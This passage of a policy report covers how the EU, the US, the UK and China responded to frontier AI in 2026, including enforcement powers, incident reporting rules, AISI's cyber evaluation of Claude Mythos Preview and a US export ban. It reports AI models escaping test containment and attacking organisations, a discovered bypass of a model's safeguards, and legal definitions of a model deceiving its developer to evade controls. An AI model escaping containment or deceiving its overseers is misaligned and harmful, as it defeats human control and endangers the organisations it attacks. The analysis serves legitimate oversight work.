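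Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission "may request" that a developer restrict a model or take it off the market (European Commission, *Article 93*). This request has the legal weight of an order to one company, because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

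The implementing regulation also lets the Commission issue urgent provisional orders before it opens formal proceedings, and these can keep a model off the market. On paper, the EU could block a model within days. But the Commission needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so it could not use these orders against a dangerous model whose developer had complied. The regulation's legal basis is also open to challenge, because it rests on two articles about evaluations and fines, and Article 93 itself does not mention provisional orders. A developer could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the legislature never granted.

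Almost all the time limits in this sequence bind the developer. The 21-day minimum protects the developer's right to reply, and the Commission has no deadline for finishing any step.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The powers took effect eight days before the procedural rules for using them, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission had consulted the public on a draft of the rules from 12 March to 9 April, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation* reports.

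On 24 August, 22 days after enforcement began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which covered security, safety and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as that suggests. He describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

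Virkkunen later said that the Commission had asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). By then, containment had already failed in two publicly known cases. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

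Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies, at least 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents the same day, according to the European Commission. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

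Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Liu proposes a strict test that counts a response only if it creates an enforceable obligation or opens a formal review. The requests would probably not meet that test, so the Commission would still not have responded more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

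The slow start fits the Commission's stated preference. In its enforcement guidance, the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice", and it expected to continue them after August. Starting with dialogue makes sense because developers have most of the evidence. But in an open letter that Uuk summarises, a group of civil society organisations and researchers urges the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

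A legal dispute could delay the cases further. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover either incident, because both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

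The exemption has limits that may help the Commission. It applies only before release, so it would not cover a test of a model that customers could already use. It also excludes "testing in real world conditions". An agent that escapes onto the internet is certainly acting in the real world, but this exclusion seems to be meant for planned trials, and neither company planned a break-in. The lawyers therefore have a serious argument for any model that was unreleased at the time. If they are right, the EU spent five years creating powers that do not cover one of the first loss-of-control problems to come up.

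### Incident reporting deadlines

An incident reporting deadline limits how long a developer can keep a serious event to itself. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the code of practice sets numerical deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed. A developer that does not sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

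California created a similar duty in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York did so in the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Text | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days | AI Office |
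| EU code of practice | A person's death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | AI Office |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
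| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

Under the code, the deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer learns of an incident, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened.

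The American deadlines apply to far fewer events, so they are less tough than they look. California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's definition largely follows California's.

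If the break-in at Hugging Face was serious enough to count as a cybersecurity breach under the EU code, OpenAI had five days to report it. Euractiv reported that the company notified the EU under the AI Act. Under SB 53, by contrast, a break-in that hurts nobody physically and costs less than $1 billion would trigger a reporting deadline only if the model had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. SB 53's 24-hour deadline is shorter than any in the EU code, but a developer might go years without having to meet it.

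California covers developers' internal use of their models, which the EU's research exemption may leave out. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from that use. Quarterly summaries are a slow way to learn about a particular model, but developers must send them even when nothing has gone wrong.

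What happens after a report depends on who receives it. The AI Office can use all the powers described above. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but it cannot order a developer to restrict a model. From 2027 it must also publish anonymised yearly summaries. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report, for up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the new office can make rules and publish reports, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state sets a deadline for its officials to act on a report.

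### Serious incidents without a system

A more important objection to the EU deadlines than their length is that the rules for general-purpose models require model developers to report incidents that the AI Act defines in terms of AI systems. A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act treats models and systems as different things. A system is a model together with whatever makes it usable, such as an interface or a set of tools, and another company often builds it.

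The objection seems fairly weak for an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers. An agent has tools and acts with some autonomy, so it fits the Act's broad definition of a system. The theft of a model's weights is a harder case. No system has malfunctioned, and none of the four harms has happened yet, although the thieves could now run the model without any safeguards. The code covers this case by adding serious cybersecurity breaches to the list and counting the deadline from when the developer learns of its model's involvement. But a voluntary code cannot change the definition in the statute. A developer that has not signed could read its duty more narrowly, and a court would have to decide whether that reading is right.

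### How long American legislatures take

SB 53 became law quickly, but only after an earlier bill had failed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they reported in June 2025. Wiener then added incident reporting rules to SB 53, which he had introduced in January with a narrower scope. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, less than three months after Wiener added those rules and exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, 694 days after Wiener introduced SB 1047.

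The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's revoked executive order. California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. By contrast, the European Commission can change its threshold unless Parliament or the governments object.

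There is less evidence on how long Congress takes. Hung and colleagues took their 684 federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The archive includes both enacted laws and bills that never passed. Each document they used had its last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on how thoroughly it addressed 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy, and the top score required clear, specific measures. The comparison with expert opinion used a survey of 272 people.

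Hung and colleagues mention in passing that several enacted documents took over a year to go from proposal to enactment. For example, a provision on research fellowships at the National Weather Service took 664 days, a law on AI training for government purchasing staff took 445, and a section of an anti-trafficking law took 435. They contrast these delays with the gap of less than 100 days between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

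These three examples are too few to support a general claim about how slow Congress is, and none of the provisions regulates a frontier model. An average based only on enacted laws would also make Congress look faster than it is, because it would leave out bills that never passed. Still, the weather fellowships provision took almost two years even though few people probably objected strongly to it, so controversy cannot be the only reason for delay.

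The scores are more informative about what the documents contain. Dangerous capabilities come up in 123 of the 684 documents, but only 40 of those 123 describe measures in any detail. Nine documents mention risks from several AI agents interacting, and only one of them describes measures in any detail. A legislature that mentions a risk early may therefore still need to legislate again before anyone has to act on it.

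### China's rules, and what it skipped

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT's release. It accepted comments until 10 May. On 13 July, it and six other agencies published the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August.

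| | China's interim measures | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | General rule by government agencies | Statute |
| First draft to entry into force | 126 days | 1,198 days |
| ChatGPT's release to entry into force | 258 days | 610 days |
| ChatGPT's release to the first binding duties for model developers | 258 days | 976 days |

The comparison is partly unfair to the EU because the Chinese agencies acted under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and so did not need a vote of the legislature. Their measures also apply to services for the public in mainland China, while the AI Act covers uses as varied as hiring software and medical devices.

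The Chinese comment period lasted 29 days, about as long as the 28 days that the European Commission allowed for its own procedural rules in 2026, so consultation doesn't seem to explain the difference. The comments, or at least the debate around them, also seem to have changed the Chinese rules. The draft made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, but under the final version they must take effective steps to improve it. The agencies also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, and exempted organisations that do not offer their models to the public.

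The steps missing from the Chinese process were mostly those that surround a comment period in the EU. Before drafting the AI Act, the Commission consulted for 116 days on a policy paper and received more than 1,200 responses. Parliament and the member states' governments then published competing versions of the text, so outsiders could see what was in dispute and lobby for changes. In China the public saw one draft and then the final version. A company had one chance to object to an article, and there was no elected opponent of the government to take up its case.

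The draft export controls of 16 October 2026 went further. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that they cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and that this duty lasts until the final list takes effect.

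This stops companies from rushing technology out of the country during the consultation, which an ordinary draft would have encouraged. But if the ministry lists a technology by mistake, the exporter has to register first and object afterwards.

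## April and May 2026: responses within days to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, almost four months before the EU could enforce its rules for model developers, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic did not plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write the code to exploit them, often without human help.

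Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could fix the flaws. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined Project Glasswing to search their own systems. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic wanted them to repair as much as possible before attackers had anything similar. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, estimated that this was six to 18 months away. His estimate was too optimistic, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed before the end of April.

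### What officials heard before the public did

US officials knew about the model before the announcement, but how long before is unclear. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had briefed senior officials across the government before "any external release", according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Many Glasswing partners had used the model for several weeks by 7 April. If the spokesperson counted their access as a release, the briefings took place in March or earlier.

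Anthropic also told Axios that it had been briefing the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American companies and public bodies defend their networks. Anthropic would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and was fighting it in court.

About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI and two security firms, according to heise online, which cited CNBC. They discussed the safe use of language models and how to respond if the technology came to favour attackers. That agenda fits Mythos Preview closely, but it would also fit a general discussion, so the call is not clear evidence that the government responded to the model before its announcement.

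The first response with a firm date came on the day of the announcement. Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury and urged them to protect their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The timing was partly luck, since many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials were worried about the whole financial system, and that the meeting was unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

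Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. He also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". That implies the government had asked for the delay, but Hassett may have been taking credit for a decision the company had already made. Graham told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, and had settled on the limited launch after feedback from a small group of early users.

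### Central banks and regulators

Anthropic's announcement gives no date for the discovery of the model's abilities, so the table counts from disclosure. It leaves out the private briefings.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Kind of act | Days from announcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Warned the heads of the largest banks | Statement | 0 |
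| 10 April | Bank of Canada | Met major banks and financial firms | Statement | 3 |
| 13 April | AISI | Published its test results | Evaluation | 6 |
| 14 April | Governor of the Bank of England | Warned of major cyber risks | Statement | 7 |
| 15 April | British ministers | Wrote to business leaders | Statement | 8 |
| 30 April | Australia's financial regulator | Wrote to banks, insurers and pension funds | Statement | 23 |
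| 5 May | CAISI | Announced testing agreements with three more developers | Voluntary agreement | 28 |
| 15 May | Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority and UK Treasury | Issued a joint warning | Statement | 38 |

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said on 14 April that central banks and regulators had to work out the model's implications quickly. He said of the news, "I think it was last Friday", according to The Star's *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). That Friday was three days after the announcement. Bailey was speaking loosely, but he does not sound as if he had been briefed in advance.

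By the end of that week, Bailey's counterparts were paying attention too. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, which most policymakers had expected to be about the conflict in the Middle East. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, a group of regulators from around the world. At his request, Anthropic agreed to brief the board's members on weaknesses the model had found in the financial system's defences, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

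By 15 April, supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) were gathering information to question banks about their readiness, according to a Reuters source cited in Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, said she expected upheaval in how organisations deal with software flaws.

The banks' response to these warnings is less clear. On 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England met to discuss frontier models and declared the financial industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Just over three weeks later, the joint British statement warned that current models already exceeded a skilled human practitioner's hacking abilities, and worked faster, on a larger scale and more cheaply. The group's declaration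 is weak evidence that banks are ready for a threat that severe, because it came from the industry itself.

The most forceful of these statements was the letter from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, or APRA (2026), which named Mythos and told firms to patch their systems promptly. It threatened stronger supervision, and enforcement where appropriate, against firms that failed to manage AI risks. But APRA had begun the work well before those 23 days, since most of the letter reports on a study it carried out in late 2025 of how large firms were using AI. Mythos Preview made publication urgent, and APRA added a paragraph about it.

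### Who did not have the model

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, even though the agency is part of the Defense Department, which had blacklisted Anthropic. CAISI was reportedly testing the model. CISA, which helps protect power plants and banks, had received a briefing but was still waiting for access. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, but it is unclear whether that contributed to the delay.

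CISA got full access to Claude Mythos Preview around the second week of June, about two months after the announcement. Even then, the White House had not set clear terms for using the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Security teams at infrastructure companies often rely on CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first, and for those two months it had to advise them without being able to run the model.

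European institutions were in a worse position. On 21 April, Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, argued that all relevant institutions should have access to Mythos, partly to avoid distorting competition (quoted in Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). Three weeks later, euro area banks still had no access. Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, told them in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026) that this did not excuse inaction, and that they should search for flaws with the AI tools they had and fix even minor ones immediately.

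According to Elderson, Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so banks could no longer safely leave minor flaws for later. It could also use a published software fix to identify the original flaw and build an attack in hours instead of weeks. Each repair by a Glasswing partner could therefore expose anyone who was slow to install it. Elderson suggested that euro area banks watch what banks with access were prioritising, but this is a slow and indirect way for them to learn about their own weaknesses.

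The European Commission's AI Office was also assessing the model without access to it. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission access to its own model with similar uses.

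Some European officials thought news coverage overstated the importance of the lack of access. Hans de Vries, a former board member of the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, told the same committee that companies were already finding and fixing flaws with less sophisticated models. This is a fair point about ordinary defence, but it does not help officials judge how dangerous the new model is.

Anthropic offered ENISA access at the end of May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* cites a person familiar with the talks, who said that EU access would probably need the US government's approval. On 1 July, 85 days after Anthropic announced the model and following a US export ban, the Commission confirmed that ENISA still did not have access, according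 to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

### What AISI found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its results on 13 April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

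One part of the evaluation used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

Those exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also ran the model through a simulated attack on a company's network, called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

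The average hides a large difference between attempts. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so the other seven runs averaged about 18. Those seven got only a little further than Opus 4.6 did on average, and the important change was that Mythos Preview sometimes completed every step.

Ten attempts are also too few to estimate how often the model completes the attack. A model that finishes three times out of ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI later tested a newer version, which finished six times out of ten. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance. The stronger evidence of improvement is that the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which targets industrial equipment.

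The first version had failed at Cooling Tower. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model got stuck in the office network and never reached the industrial part of the problem.

AISI's other warnings mostly concerned how far the results apply to real networks. The simulated networks had no human defenders or defensive software, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The testers had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

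AISI's cap of 100 million tokens per attempt, however, probably lowered the results, because the model was still making progress as it approached the cap. At the prices Anthropic announced, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on what share of them the model wrote rather than read, so a criminal group could afford several attempts.

AISI had tested only part of what Anthropic claimed. Its tests on simulated networks could not confirm that the model had found thousands of flaws in real software. The best public evidence for that claim was a handful of flaws that Anthropic described in detail after the software's maintainers had fixed them, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic fingerprint, which would let it prove later that it had known about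 the flaw.

### How a test can take six days

AISI could publish so quickly because it had done most of the work before it had the model. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote under its former name, the institute designs its tests, has them reviewed and approves a draft report with the kinds of claims it expects to make, all before it connects the model. It had also run The Last Ones on earlier models, so it had scores to compare with.

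The developer then has to provide suitable access. AISI asks for the version the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch off safeguards and train the model further. Without this access, a low score might only show that the model refused the task. AISI's staff talk to the developer's own evaluators during the test, and AISI wants a guarantee that the developer will not log what its staff do.

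AISI starts with automated exercises, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. If the results are surprising, staff spend another week or two trying to get more out of the model by hand. If the model shows a large jump in ability, specialists may study it for several weeks, sometimes running trials that compare people using the model with people using only a search engine. AISI reports its findings to the developer, ideally before release, and publishes some of them.

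By those estimates, six days would be too short for even the lightest test and its write-up. AISI may have become faster, but it probably also started work before the release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes a decision in September 2026 as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, which implies that AISI had Mythos Preview before its release. The six-day gap therefore shows how soon the public got an independent result, but is a poor measure of how long the work took.

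### Two testing bodies since 2023

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak launched it that November at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was then called the AI Safety Institute, and three months later it reported having two dozen researchers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). By May 2026 it had about 100 staff and £360 million of government money. It pays staff outside its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and some employees turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

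The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up within NIST, its standards agency, after President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). These agreements were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

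The Trump administration kept the American institute after the executive order behind it ended, and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new version as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name that February.

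Both bodies kept working with the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI gave them unpublished tools and details of the companies' safeguards so that they could look for ways around those safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering research and testing before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships and completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. NIST did not present any of this as a response to Mythos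 Preview, and negotiations with three large companies may well have started before April.

CAISI had about $10 million for this work in 2026, according to The Star, far less than its British counterpart. It can test models that anyone can download, such as the DeepSeek models it evaluated in 2025, without an agreement with the developer. It depends on developers for access to closed models and to any model before release.

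Neither body could make a developer hand over a model, delay a release or fix a problem. AI Safety Institute guidance from 2024 states that the institute "is not a regulator" and is not responsible for developers' release decisions. Its researchers do not learn how companies train their best models. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system the following month but did not rule out a law.

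### Fast tests, but no new obligations

By the end of May, 54 days after the announcement, no government had issued a general rule in response to Mythos Preview. The White House published an executive order in June, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the arrangement it set out was "voluntary". Under Liu's strict test, none of the acts in the table clearly counts as a response.

The financial regulators did have binding rules to enforce, so banks had to take their letters and questions seriously. The ECB could cite the EU's existing law on banks' digital resilience, and APRA its general standards on managing risk. But these rules apply to the banks that might be attacked, and gave the regulators no authority over who could use the model or when Anthropic could release it.

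The episode was arguably a success for voluntary cooperation. Anthropic told US officials about the model before it told the public, kept it away from most potential attackers and gave defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. AISI checked some of the company's claims and published its results, including their limits, within a week. No statute required any of this, and one probably would not have produced it faster. The EU already had a law on frontier models, but its AI Office spent the spring asking for access to Mythos Preview.

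A less reassuring interpretation is that governments learned what Anthropic chose to tell them, when it chose to. The company picked the early partners and gave the model to British testers but not to the EU's. CISA received briefings about the model but waited two months for access. A developer that was less cautious, or more worried about a competitor, could have released the same model in April without notifying anyone.

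The second reading seems closer to the truth, though AISI's result depended on more than Anthropic's goodwill. Access to the model on 7 April would not have given the AI Office a tested set of exercises, scores from earlier models or a draft report. Governments can prepare those themselves, but without the power to compel access, they need the developer's consent each time. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it gave the model to American testers but not to AISI, according to a Financial Times report cited by ITPro. A week earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

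## June and July 2026: a model withdrawn three days after release

Neither government testing body could stop a release, but another office in the US Commerce Department did. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the department sent the company a letter barring it from giving foreigners access to either model without a licence. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone that evening. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that left pre-release testing voluntary.

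### Executive Order 14409

Trump had planned to sign the order in May. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), he called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly because several technology executives had objected, and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June, 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

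The main concession was that officials would get up to 30 days with a new model instead of 90. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, calls this a minor win for the industry in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. He thinks the rest of the order is much the same as earlier drafts.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) assigns three departments to lead the work on frontier models: the Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon) through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through CISA. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

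The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA and White House officials. A developer cannot tell from public documents whether its model is covered, so it has to ask.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for covered models. Under the order, a developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials would choose together. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release instead. If the partners get the model a month before the public, officials could see it two months before the public does.

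Thirty days would cover AISI's usual tests but could be tight for a model with a large jump in ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks and that major developers may decline to take part. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. As Just Security pointed out, Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a new statute or an existing power, and the order cited no such power.

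The disclaimer also governs only how to read that one section. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including Commerce's power over exports. The letter to Anthropic was therefore consistent with the wording of the order, even if it surprised people who had taken the order as a promise.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, as Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos had fewer, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours trying to bypass Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being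 diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from Fable's release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 0 |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes a licence requirement; Anthropic shuts off both models | 3 |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government | 14 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | 17 |
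| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | 21 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 | 22 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | 30 |

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported a way past Fable's safeguards. Officials gave several reasons for the ban, which do not fit together very well. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) quotes an administration official as saying that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the ban a last resort. *A Kill Switch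 for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account, in which the government had asked Anthropic to repair the safeguard or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused.

Each reason would justify a ban of a different length. A ban prompted by foreign spies would last as long as the spies were interested, while one prompted by a faulty safeguard could end once Anthropic repaired it. Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguard and made promises about future releases. Sacks's explanation fits that outcome best.

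It is less clear whether Anthropic refused a request. The official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause. Anthropic mentioned no such request that night and called the order a misunderstanding. The person close to the company told Reuters that the administration had made contact on the Friday, the day of the letter. If this was the first contact, Anthropic had a few hours at most to respond.

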